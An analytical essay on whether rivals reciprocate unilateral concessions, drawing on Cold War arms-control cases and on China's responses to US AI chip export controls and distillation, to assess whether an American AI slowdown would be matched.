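In his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way of making concessions called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. He thought the superpowers distrusted each other too much to negotiate, since each took the other's offers for tricks. Under GRIT, one side starts with a concession of its own. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) describes this step as small and reversible enough to be safe, but large and clear enough to convince the adversary that something has changed. If the adversary responds with a comparable step, the first side takes a bigger one. If not, the first side can undo its step without losing much.

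Osgood wanted governments to announce each step in advance as part of a declared policy, so that the rival wouldn't mistake it for a coincidence. He thought they should invite a response without demanding one, and carry out the step on schedule even if the rival had promised nothing. Throughout, they would keep enough nuclear weapons to retaliate against an attack.

A supporter of this approach, quoted in *Unilateral Initiatives*, argued that the arms race was a series of unilateral acts, so unilateral acts could also reverse it. The comparison is imperfect because a government needs some trust in its rival to give up missiles but not to build them.

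### Kennedy's test halt, 1963

On 10 June 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't. The risk was small, because the United States had finished a large series of atmospheric tests the previous November and could keep testing underground. Moscow could check the halt itself, since aircraft and ground stations can detect radioactive material from an atmospheric explosion thousands of kilometres away.

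The Soviet government printed the whole speech in its main newspapers and stopped jamming an American radio broadcast of it, according to The Diplomat (2014). The next day it dropped its objection to an American-backed plan to send UN observers to Yemen. The two governments agreed on a hotline ten days after the speech, and by 25 July their negotiators had completed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned all nuclear tests except those underground. They also made reciprocal cuts in defence budgets, troops in Central Europe and the production of nuclear material for weapons, according to the Belfer Center.

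The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called all this "the Kennedy experiment" and treated it as a partial test of Osgood's theory. In his account, the Americans slowed the exchange that autumn because West Germany was objecting, an election year was coming, and they worried that public hopes were rising too fast.

Kennedy's speech probably deserves only part of the credit for the treaty. In it, he announced that Khrushchev had already agreed to hold test-ban talks in Moscow. According to Russia Matters, Kennedy's team had also consulted the Soviets informally beforehand. The New York Review of Books attributes the treaty largely to the shock of the Cuban missile crisis and to Khrushchev's desperate need to escape the cost of the arms race.

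Russia Matters also counts a Soviet pause in testing as a response. But the Soviet Union had carried out its last atmospheric test in December 1962, so it could match Kennedy's halt without changing its behavior. Its reversal over Yemen is better evidence of a reaction, because it had blocked the plan until the day after the speech.

In an earlier halt, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped nuclear testing in late 1958 without signing a treaty. The former diplomat Goodby recounts that Khrushchev broke the halt in the late summer of 1961 with a series of tests that included the largest nuclear explosion ever. Such a series takes months to prepare, so Soviet engineers must have been working on it while their government was still observing the halt. An outsider who checked only for explosions would have seen a rival matching American restraint for nearly three years.

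### Biological weapons, 1969

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon ended American development of biological weapons and kept only research on defences. The decision followed months of study by the National Security Council, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. The historian Wright argues that Nixon partly satisfied his critics by giving up the weapons with the least military use and keeping the herbicides and tear gas that American forces were using in Vietnam.

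The Soviet Union seemed to respond after 16 months. It had insisted that any treaty also cover chemical weapons, but in March 1971 it dropped that demand and proposed banning biological weapons alone, according to the encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention*. The treaty opened for signature in April 1972. It did not provide for inspections, and compliance would have been difficult to check anyway, because vaccine research uses the same germs and a laboratory can destroy them quickly.

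The Soviet Union then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. By 1974 it had set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. British and American experts confirmed the violations only after visiting Soviet sites in the early 1990s.

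Moscow's motives were more complex than a wish to exploit the end of the American programme. The Soviet programme dated from the 1920s, and by the early 1970s prominent Soviet biologists were telling the leadership that genetic engineering would make new kinds of weapons possible. They might have persuaded the leadership even if the American programme had continued. Soviet officials also doubted that the American programme had ended. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy head and later defected, recalled that his colleagues thought the Americans had merely hidden their work better.

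American intelligence sent Moscow false reports that the United States still had a secret programme, using Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who secretly worked for the FBI and the CIA. Historians can't tell how much those reports influenced the Soviet decision to expand. But a Soviet leader who believed them would have thought the United States had made no concession, so the expansion is a poor guide to how Moscow would have responded to a concession it could verify.

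### Gorbachev's moratorium, 1985–87

The United States was the rival in the third case. Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. He extended the halt three times. The United States carried out more than 20 tests before the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

The United States had already given its reasons for refusing to halt nuclear tests. At the end of 1984, a State Department official writing "on behalf of the President" rejected a private research group's proposal for a joint halt. He said that nobody could be sure of verifying a test ban and that tests were important for keeping the American deterrent credible, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests*. Gorbachev wasn't yet in power, so this refusal can't have been a reaction to him.

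Gorbachev tried to answer the objection about verification. In December 1985 he wrote to President Reagan that if the United States joined the halt, American inspectors could come to the Soviet Union to resolve questions about cheating. Time reported that the administration, which had dismissed the halt as propaganda, suddenly began to listen. The following summer, Moscow let private American scientists set up seismometers near its main test site. The United States kept testing anyway, which suggests that its wish to do so mattered more than its doubts about verification.

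In April 1986, Gorbachev asked visiting members of Congress, "Why not test his [Gorbachev's] intentions by accepting our proposal?", according to a record that the National Security Archive published. Some of them wanted to accept it. That August, the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year, but it dropped the measure before Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik in October. Anyone who treated the United States as a single actor would have missed how close the House came to responding.

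Gorbachev was also losing support at home because of the halt. *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* (Los Angeles Times, 1986) reports that when he extended it in August 1986, he acknowledged "the tone of alarm" in letters from Soviet citizens who feared for the country's security. In a December memo, Zaykov, Sokolov and colleagues (1986), a group that included the defence minister, proposed announcing that Soviet tests would resume after the first American test of 1987. The Americans tested on 3 February and the Soviet Union on 26 February. The Soviet strategy was reactive to the end, but the American strategy on testing looks fixed for the whole period.

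Reagan's supporters can reply that refusing worked. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped making a treaty on medium-range missiles conditional on other arms agreements, and he later agreed to scrap a new short-range missile as well, according to History News Network. The treaty signed that December eliminated a whole class of missiles, with unusually thorough inspections. The United States accepted this deal readily enough, since it had proposed eliminating both sides' medium-range missiles in 1981. Concessions got an agreement when they offered something the rival already wanted, but got nothing when they concerned something it wanted to keep.

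The United States changed its position on testing a few years later. Gorbachev declared another halt in October 1991, and Congress halted American tests the following year. By then the Soviet Union no longer existed, and the case for designing new warheads was much weaker.

### The cuts of 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and stand its bombers down from alert. It would not wait for a Soviet promise. Bush called Gorbachev that day to warn him, and on 5 October Gorbachev called back with matching Soviet cuts, according to History News Network's *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts* (2016). When Bush announced further cuts the following January, Russian President Boris Yeltsin replied the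 next day.

Koch reports in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* that the American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, although decisions other than the initiatives contributed to the drop. In *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, Sokov and Potter (2018) recommend the exchange of initiatives as a model for times when treaties aren't possible.

No inspectors checked any of this. Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* describes the promises as unverifiable and only politically binding, and American officials later accused Russia of not completing its share. But Gorbachev had strong reasons of his own to make the cuts. A failed coup in August had raised fears that Moscow might lose control of its nuclear weapons, some of which were in republics about to leave the union. Bush shared that fear. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, his staff took about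 three weeks to put together a package of American steps meant to lure Gorbachev into responding in kind.

Bush also had good reason to expect a response, because his proposals took up ideas that Gorbachev had put forward years earlier (National Security Archive, 2016). In a sense, the United States was responding to Gorbachev.

### The anti-satellite pledge of 2022

In November 2021, Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, leaving more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris. The following April, the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of missiles launched from Earth against satellites, and invited other countries to join. Anyone with a good radar can see the debris from such a test, and the United States called the commitment "verifiable and attributable by many parties", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022).

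According to Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*, 37 countries have joined the United States in committing not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests. Most gave up nothing, since only the United States, Russia, China and India have ever destroyed a satellite this way, and Russia, China and India did not join. The UN General Assembly backed the idea by 155 votes to 9, with Russia and China voting against and India abstaining. In a joint statement published by the Russian Foreign Ministry (2022), Russia, China and five other governments called the commitment "a step in the right direction, although insufficient" and said they wanted a treaty against placing weapons in orbit.

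The United States gave up little by making the pledge. It hadn't destroyed a satellite since 2008, and the Defense Department supported the pledge because debris endangers American satellites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* argues that a country can show that an anti-satellite weapon works without destroying a satellite, for example by testing it against missiles. The Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome* concludes that each side offers binding rules only where it gives up little it values. The pledge would have barred only one of the eleven known or suspected flight tests of Russia's main system listed in the Secure World Foundation's *Russian Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024).

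Neither Russia nor China has run a known destructive test since the pledge, but this is weak evidence that they are following it. They had conducted two between January 2007 and April 2022, or about 0.13 a year. At that rate, the chance of seeing none in the four years and seven months to early December 2026 is

$$e^{-0.13 \times 4.6} \approx 0.55$$

If a rival that followed the pledge would certainly have run no tests, the likelihood ratio is 0.55. An analyst who was 50% confident that the two countries were ignoring the pledge should now be about 35% confident.

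Meanwhile, the competition has moved to weapons that the pledge doesn't cover. In September 2026, the United States disclosed that it had weapons in orbit. In late October, China fired an interceptor from a satellite, apparently at a missile launched from Earth. *New Details On China's Orbital Missile Interceptor Test* (Altman, 2026) quotes the commander of American forces in the Pacific as saying he was "surprised by the brazenness" of the test. Two of the sources cited in *Pentagon "Aware" Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) said it left no dangerous debris field. China can hardly have developed the interceptor in the few weeks after the American disclosure, so the timing doesn't show that China was responding to it.

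### Verification and the rival's own interest

| Concession | What else was happening | Could the rival check it? | Response | Delay | What the rival wanted or planned anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US halts atmospheric tests, 1963 | Aftermath of the Cuban missile crisis | Yes, from a distance | Treaty, hotline and some arms cuts | One day to several months | Lower arms costs; it had agreed to talks and wasn't testing |
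| US gives up biological weapons, 1969 | Vietnam War; first talks on strategic arms | Hardly | Signed a treaty, then secretly expanded its programme | 16 months to accept a separate ban | An old programme, with new interest in genetics |
| Soviet Union halts all tests, 1985 | American missile-defence plans | Mostly, and it could have had inspectors | Kept testing | No match in almost 19 months | To keep testing |
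| US cuts short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | Failed coup in Moscow | Only partly | Similar cuts | 8 days | Similar cuts, and tighter control of its weapons |
| US renounces destructive anti-satellite tests, 2022 | War in Ukraine; later, American plans for orbital interceptors | Yes | Russia and China refused to join, but no known destructive tests | No pledge in over four years | A ban on weapons in orbit |

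These outcomes fit the rival's own interests better than they fit the availability of verification. In 1991 the Soviet Union matched cuts that nobody could fully check, because it wanted to make cuts of its own. The United States wanted to go on testing in 1985, so it turned down a halt to testing that came with an offer of inspectors.

Verification seems to have affected how unwilling rivals behaved. When others could detect violations, as with nuclear and anti-satellite tests, governments that didn't want a limit refused it openly. The Soviet Union could hide its biological weapons, so it signed the Biological Weapons Convention and broke it. An open refusal is better for the side that made the concession, because that side knows its rival has refused and can reverse the concession.

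Inferring what a rival wanted from what it did risks circular reasoning. The 1984 State Department letter and Gorbachev's early disarmament proposals help avoid this because they date from before the concessions. The evidence for 1963 is less clear, since Khrushchev also wanted to save money in 1961, when he broke the earlier halt.

### Why the record flatters concessions

Leaders tend to make concessions when they think the rival will respond. Kennedy had sounded out Moscow, and Bush was answering proposals Gorbachev had already made. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of 100 rivals would match a concession. Leaders can partly tell which ones, so they make a concession to 80% of the willing rivals and 20% of the unwilling ones. That produces 24 matched concessions and 14 unmatched ones. A historian counting these would find that rivals matched 63% of concessions, although only 30% of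 all rivals would have matched one.

Other kinds of selection make concessions look less effective than they are. Governments like to give up things they hardly need, as the United States did in 1969 and 2022, and a rival has less reason to reciprocate when they do. A leader who doubts that the rival will respond may also never make an offer that the rival would have answered.

Famous cases are also a poor sample because people remember the dramatic ones. Goldstein and Freeman, in *Three-Way Street*, avoided this by studying some forty years of ordinary dealings among the United States, the Soviet Union and China. They used event data, which researchers compile by going through news reports and scoring each act of one government towards another, from very hostile to very cooperative. Three countries give six series, such as China's behaviour towards the United States and America's towards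 China. The method, called vector autoregression, predicts each series from the past values of all six. In simplified form, the equation for China's behaviour towards the United States is

$$C_t = rC_{t-1} + mA_{t-1} + \text{effects of the other four series}$$

Here C is how cooperatively China treats the United States, and A is how cooperatively the United States treats China. The coefficient r measures routine, a bureaucracy's tendency to repeat what it did last time, and m measures reciprocity. As with Soviet arms spending, a small reaction can build up over time if routine is strong.

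Goldstein and Freeman found that the three powers' behaviour was a fairly stable mix of routine and reciprocity, and that the links among them were complex and unequal. Relations between two of the powers could also affect the third, so a study of the superpowers alone would miss some of the influences on their behaviour. They concluded that cooperative initiatives, followed by responses in kind, could lead to cooperation. *Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97* later used the same method to study 12 pairs of countries and found reciprocity in nearly all the pairs in sustained conflict.

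These results are more encouraging than the mixed findings on arms spending, probably because most of the acts in event data are statements, visits and protests, which are easier to change. A foreign ministry can answer a friendly speech within days, while changing a missile programme involves factories and budgets. China might therefore answer a milder American tone on AI with a milder tone of its own, without changing its training runs. The method also does not remove selection entirely, since governments still choose when to be friendly.

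### What five cases can support

Rivals clearly matched two of the five concessions, those of 1963 and 1991. If the five were a random sample and the analyst had no other information, the 90% range for the true rate of matching would be about 15% to 73%. The sample isn't random, so the real uncertainty is larger. These five cases are no reason to abandon the starting range of 35% to 80% for a fixed rival, which came from the record of arms races.

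The cases count against sweeping claims on either side. Harold Brown's line that the Soviets built when America cut doesn't fit 1991. The United States kept testing in 1986, during a Soviet halt that lasted a year and a half, which counts against the idea that restraint reliably brings restraint. A Chinese analyst might give that case extra weight because Washington was the side that declined to reciprocate.

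Verifying an AI slowdown would probably be most like verifying a ban on biological weapons, because outsiders can't easily tell what a data centre's chips are computing. China could promise to match an American slowdown and carry on in secret. Even if it wanted to slow down, it might doubt that the Americans had done so. The history is also a reason to look for evidence, from before any American offer, that Chinese leaders wanted limits on AI for their own reasons. One example is the security minister's call in September for more oversight of AI, though he said nothing about limiting training runs.

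## How China answered chip controls

In AI, the American and Chinese governments have reacted to each other most often over chips. Since October 2022, the United States has repeatedly tightened its export controls and occasionally loosened them, giving Beijing and Chinese companies a series of changes to respond to. This is the closest thing in the AI rivalry to a repeated test of how China reacts to American policy. But it only tests how China responds when Washington cuts off or restores its supplies, not how it would respond to a deliberate slowdown in American AI development, which Washington has never tried.

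### Four years of tightening and loosening

| Date | American step | What followed in China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Tightened: no sales of the best AI chips or the tools to make them | A complaint to the World Trade Organization; companies bought slower Nvidia chips that the rule still allowed |
| October 2023 | Tightened: covered those slower chips too | Export permits for graphite, three days later |
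| December 2024 | Tightened: more tools, fast memory, about 140 more blacklisted companies | A ban on selling the US gallium, germanium and antimony, one day later |
| April 2025 | Tightened: stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 | Companies relied on stockpiles and domestic chips |
| July 2025 | Loosened: allowed the H20 again | Regulators discouraged companies from buying it |
| September 2025 | Tightened: extended the blacklist to subsidiaries | Broad new controls on rare earths; both sides suspended their measures in November |
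| December 2025 | Loosened: allowed the stronger H200 | Beijing first blocked it, then approved some purchases |
| November 2026 | Tightened: restricted remote access to chips abroad | Large companies began moving 2027 budgets to domestic chips |

The table leaves out the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

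Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China, making it weak enough to satisfy earlier American export rules. The United States banned its sale to China in April 2025 but allowed it again in July. Chinese companies wanted the chip, and Nvidia ordered 300,000 more from its manufacturer. But on 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks, and officials then pressed companies to buy domestic chips. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended in April. From August to October it sold about $50 million, though slow American licensing also held sales back.

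Beijing had reason to distrust the offer because the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had just said he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. If Beijing believed him, that could have been reason enough to refuse the chips, whatever it thought about AI safety or the pace of the race.

The second loosening concerned the H200, which has more than six times the processing power of the H20 by the measure in the American rules. On 2 December 2025, Chhabra testified for Anthropic that Washington should resist pressure to sell China chips like the H200 (*Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, 2025). Six days later, President Trump said he would allow H200 sales to China in return for 25% of the revenue. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese customs officers first turned the chip away, and that Beijing then let ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent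 buy several hundred thousand. If those reports are right, Beijing weighs its need for computing power against its wish for independence from American chips, and allows imports when the chip is good enough.

The remote-access rule took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, said the rule would stop them from using such rentals to get around existing limits. A data centre anywhere now needs licensed chips if it gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. Data centres already above that level have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

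### Which government policies were new

Beijing was subsidising chips long before the controls. Anthropic points out that the industrial strategy Made in China 2025 and the national chip fund both predate them. The fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The third round came on the usual five-year schedule. If it had grown by the same proportion as the second, it would have been about 300 billion yuan, so the controls might account for an extra 44 billion, or 15%. This estimate is crude because it rests on only two earlier rounds. It could also be too low, because Washington blacklisted Huawei a few months before the 2019 round, which may have made that round larger too.

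Beijing let its companies buy whatever Nvidia offered until the controls, and only later discouraged them from buying American chips. It already wanted to rely less on foreign suppliers. The doctrine of "dual circulation", which dates from 2020, was in Chhabra's words "designed to make China independent from global inputs". China had less to lose by refusing American chips once Washington had banned the best of them and Huawei had a substitute to sell.

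Retaliation is the clearest example of China reacting to American policy. Beijing announced its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony the day after an American rule, and that timing is hard to explain any other way. Other cases are less clear. The Cairo Review counts the rare-earth restrictions of spring 2025 as retaliation for American technology controls, but Beijing announced them two days after Trump's worldwide tariffs, which are the more likely trigger.

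### How companies adapted

Chinese companies responded mainly by getting more out of each chip, renting computing power abroad, buying smuggled chips, and training their models on the outputs of American models.

*America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) describes greater efficiency as an unintended effect of the controls and cites DeepSeek's R1 model as an example. Companies have other reasons to save computing power, so some of this would have happened without the controls. Z.AI, another leading Chinese developer, released GLM-5.4 on 23 November 2026 and said a new design let the model, which has 750 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), match models about three times as large. The release came four days after the remote-access rule took effect, but the company must have begun the work much earlier.

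Chip smuggling into China exists only because of the controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Offshore computing is only partly a response to the controls. Chinese cloud companies already had foreign data centres for their foreign customers, but the controls gave developers in China a reason to train models abroad too.

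Distillation is also common outside China, so Chinese companies would probably have used it even with plenty of chips, though a shortage makes it more attractive. In AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a former Alibaba engineer tells Reuters that a developer can pay once for an American model's answer to a hard question and use it repeatedly in training.

### How far behind Chinese models are

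If the controls slowed China, the effect should appear in the American lead. Estimates of that lead depend heavily on what the analyst compares. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, while CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, runs its own evaluations. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's estimate for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Stanford University and Bloomberg Intelligence compare test scores directly. Caixin Global (2026) gives Stanford's figure, and *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives Bloomberg Intelligence's.

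| Estimate | Comparison | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Mozilla | Chinese open-weight models and the American frontier | 4 months |
| Stanford | Top Chinese and American models, 2026 report | 2.7% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | Chinese and American models, June 2026 | 6%, down from 9% in May |

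Epoch AI also reports a four-month gap since January 2026 between open-weight and closed models from any country. Readers can easily mistake this for an estimate of how far China is behind the United States.

A small difference in percentage scores may still take many months to close, because scores bunch together when most good models pass most of a test. The size of the gap also depends on the test. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 with results on 35 benchmarks of its own choosing. It beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to a count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). British and American government testers found a much wider gap in cyberattack ability. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for top American models, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack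 ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). CAISI cautions that Kimi K3's score rests on a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

None of these figures can measure the controls' effect, because Epoch AI's series starts in 2023, after the first controls. There was hardly a comparable contest before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Recent forecasts are more pessimistic about China. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes pressure on both chips and access to American models. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the gap could reach nine months, which would be only slightly worse than the average since 2023.

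### Slower now, more self-reliant later

Those who think the controls worked rely mainly on figures about chips. Anthropic cites an analysis that found Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Five months earlier, Chhabra had testified that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best and that their makers probably produced about a hundred times as many. Together, his figures would put Chinese output at about a quarter of 1% of American output, a sixteenth of the 2026 estimate for Huawei. The estimates cover different years and companies, but so large a difference between figures from Anthropic shows how uncertain they are. China also has access to more computing power than it produces, since its companies import, rent and smuggle foreign chips.

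Chinese executives provide better evidence. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of receiving American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the worry that imports would delay self-sufficiency. An executive who wants to import chips has a reason to say this, but Chinese officials also have a reason to deny it, which is to convince Washington that the controls are pointless.

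Critics of the controls answer that they created customers for Huawei. Jensen Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced chips had fallen from 95% to zero. At the time, Huawei was planning to double output of its main AI chip in 2026. The Cairo Review adds that Huawei is rebuilding the whole Chinese chip supply chain, and that the controls have cost Western and Asian chip companies hundreds of billions of dollars.

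Both sides' numbers can be right. If Nvidia's output tripled (an invented figure) while Huawei's went from 4% to 2% of Nvidia's, Huawei would still have produced 50% more. The controls could therefore have held back Chinese models while giving domestic chipmakers the customers they had lacked. Brundage and Werner take roughly this view. They think the controls slowed China's catching up on balance but only delayed its development of very powerful AI.

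There is better evidence that the controls changed Chinese companies' behaviour than that they hardened Beijing's strategy. Companies had preferred Nvidia's chips despite their government's wishes, and many now have commercial reasons to buy Chinese ones. Beijing was already pursuing self-reliance, and nobody can observe how firmly it would have done so without the controls.

### How much Chinese progress depends on American supplies

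In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, that names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The three American agencies write that these companies took billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the core of the companies' strategy and think it made development much faster and cheaper.

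The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core, but this isn't strong evidence. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even a hypothetical 10 billion distilled tokens would be less than 0.1% of the total. Distillation could still be decisive, because a small amount of well-chosen material can matter a lot late in training, but the number of tokens doesn't show that. The agencies also list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released it in September 2025, eight months after R1.

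Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used distillation, turning about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. They warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. AsiaOne reports that two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The documents aren't enough to settle this disagreement, because many describe small, cheap models for industry rather than the leading Chinese ones.

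The effects of American companies blocking distillation are more informative. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026. It missed that date partly because the blocking had become more effective, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The source added that the new chip rule could push the release into 2027. Other unnamed sources said Moonshot expects to go a year or more between major releases, up from six months, if it loses all its overseas computing power.

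Doubling the time between Moonshot's releases would halve its rate of progress if each release still brought the same improvement. But a model that takes a year may improve more than one that takes six months. The estimate also assumes a complete loss of access, while the rule still allows licences and small amounts of rented computing power. These reports are evidence of substantial dependence in the short run, but they rely on a few unnamed people.

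### Would slower American releases slow China?

*America First* suggests that if Chinese companies follow American models, the United States could slow AI progress worldwide by pacing its own models, without a treaty. A simple model can test this. Measure progress in months of American progress at today's pace, and suppose that

$$\text{China's monthly progress} = h + k \times \text{gap}$$

Here h is the progress Chinese companies would make each month without American models, relative to America's monthly progress, and k is the share of the gap they close each month by learning from those models. If the gap stays at Epoch AI's average of seven months, China must be progressing as fast as America, so h + 7k = 1. Many values of h and k fit this equation, so China could be making a fifth of its progress on its own (h = 0.2) or four-fifths (h = 0.8), and the gap would be the same today.

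The table shows what happens if American progress then halves. The values of h are invented.

| h | Chinese progress in the first year | Gap after a year | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9.3 months | 3.7 months | China slows to the American pace, 2.6 months behind |
| 0.5 | 10.0 months | 3.0 months | China slows to the American pace and draws almost level |
| 0.8 | 11.1 months | 1.9 months | China overtakes after about 18 months and continues at 0.8 |

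Without the American slowdown, China would have made 12 months of progress in that year. So China slows down in all three cases, but only a little at first, because it is still far behind and can learn from the United States. The United States loses about half to three-quarters of its lead. Over a longer period, the argument holds only if h is no greater than the new American pace.

Blocking distillation would help preserve the lead. If American companies halved k when they slowed down, China would make 8.4 months of progress in the first year in the middle row, and the gap would still be 4.6 months. This is why Amodei combines pacing at home with pressure on China, although the pressure may make Beijing less willing to agree to anything.

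Chinese companies might also raise h. They would have more reason to do their own research if they could no longer copy, and the government might fund that research if it saw a chance to overtake. Kimi K3's weak cyber score might mean that distillation transfers only some abilities, particularly if American companies restrict access to the most dangerous ones, but one benchmark is little evidence for that.

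Another objection is that Chinese companies can learn only from models they can reach. If American companies delayed public releases but kept improving their models in private, China would slow down and the American lead would grow. This would not be pacing, because the private models would be as dangerous as before. A real slowdown in American training would not by itself reduce China's supply of chips, and might increase it, because American companies would compete less for rented computing power. The opposite happened after the November rule, when Asian data centres looked for American customers to replace Chinese ones, according to The Business Times.

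### From pressure to restraint

A government that loses access to chips will look for other sources whether or not it would match a slowdown. After 2022, Chinese companies worked on efficiency, smuggled chips and bought domestic ones. Almost everything they did would be expected whether China's strategy was fixed or depended on American choices, so it has a likelihood ratio close to one and barely helps distinguish the two. The American decisions to sell the H20 and H200 offered China the means to go faster, so they were not restraint in AI. Beijing's reluctance to accept the chips is better evidence of its fear of dependence than of how it would respond if American laboratories slowed down.

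China's responses to the chip controls are evidence against the idea that Beijing ignores what Washington does. Beijing answered some rules within days, and companies changed their budgets within weeks. So if China went a year without responding to a visible American slowdown, slow decision-making would be a poor explanation.

In autumn 2025, Washington suspended its rule on subsidiaries for a year, and Beijing suspended its new rare-earth controls for the same period. This exchange comes closest to showing how Beijing responds to restraint. But each side gave up only a weeks-old measure and got relief from the other's in return, so it is weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to a slowdown that required a larger sacrifice. It is some evidence that Beijing will trade one limit for another when the terms are specific. Lutnick had also linked the return of the H20 chip to a deal on rare-earth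 magnets, so Chinese officials may have concluded that American policy responds to pressure.

The reversals have probably also made American promises less believable. Washington banned the H20 and allowed it again within about three months, then allowed the H200 and a year later restricted access to chips abroad. A Chinese leader deciding whether to match an American slowdown would have to ask how long the slowdown would last. If Beijing comes to see American AI as a threat to the Communist Party's rule, it might respond much more aggressively. Brundage and Werner warned in April 2025 that China could then build a 5 or 10 gigawatt data centre much faster than the United States could, though they didn't think Beijing saw American AI that way yet.

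## Getting new evidence from experiments, forecasts and trial offers

Nobody has seen how Beijing would respond to a deliberate American slowdown, so analysts need new evidence. Laboratory games, war games and forecasts are fairly cheap and put nobody's lead at risk, but their participants are not the rival. A *trial offer*, which is a limited, reversible and verifiable step made to see how the rival responds, costs more but gets an answer from the rival itself.

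### A race between volunteers

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* to find out what makes people take risks in a race. They recruited 338 people online, 44% of them South African and 11% Polish, and matched them in pairs. Each person played a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. They then saw each other's choice. Unsafe development also earned more points in each round:

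| Player's choice | If the opponent is safe | If the opponent is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

A race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and the players didn't know when it would end. Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied split them. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment.

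For a race of nine rounds, these rules give the following expected payoffs:

| Player | Opponent | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | Always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always unsafe | Always safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Unsafe once, otherwise safe | Always safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
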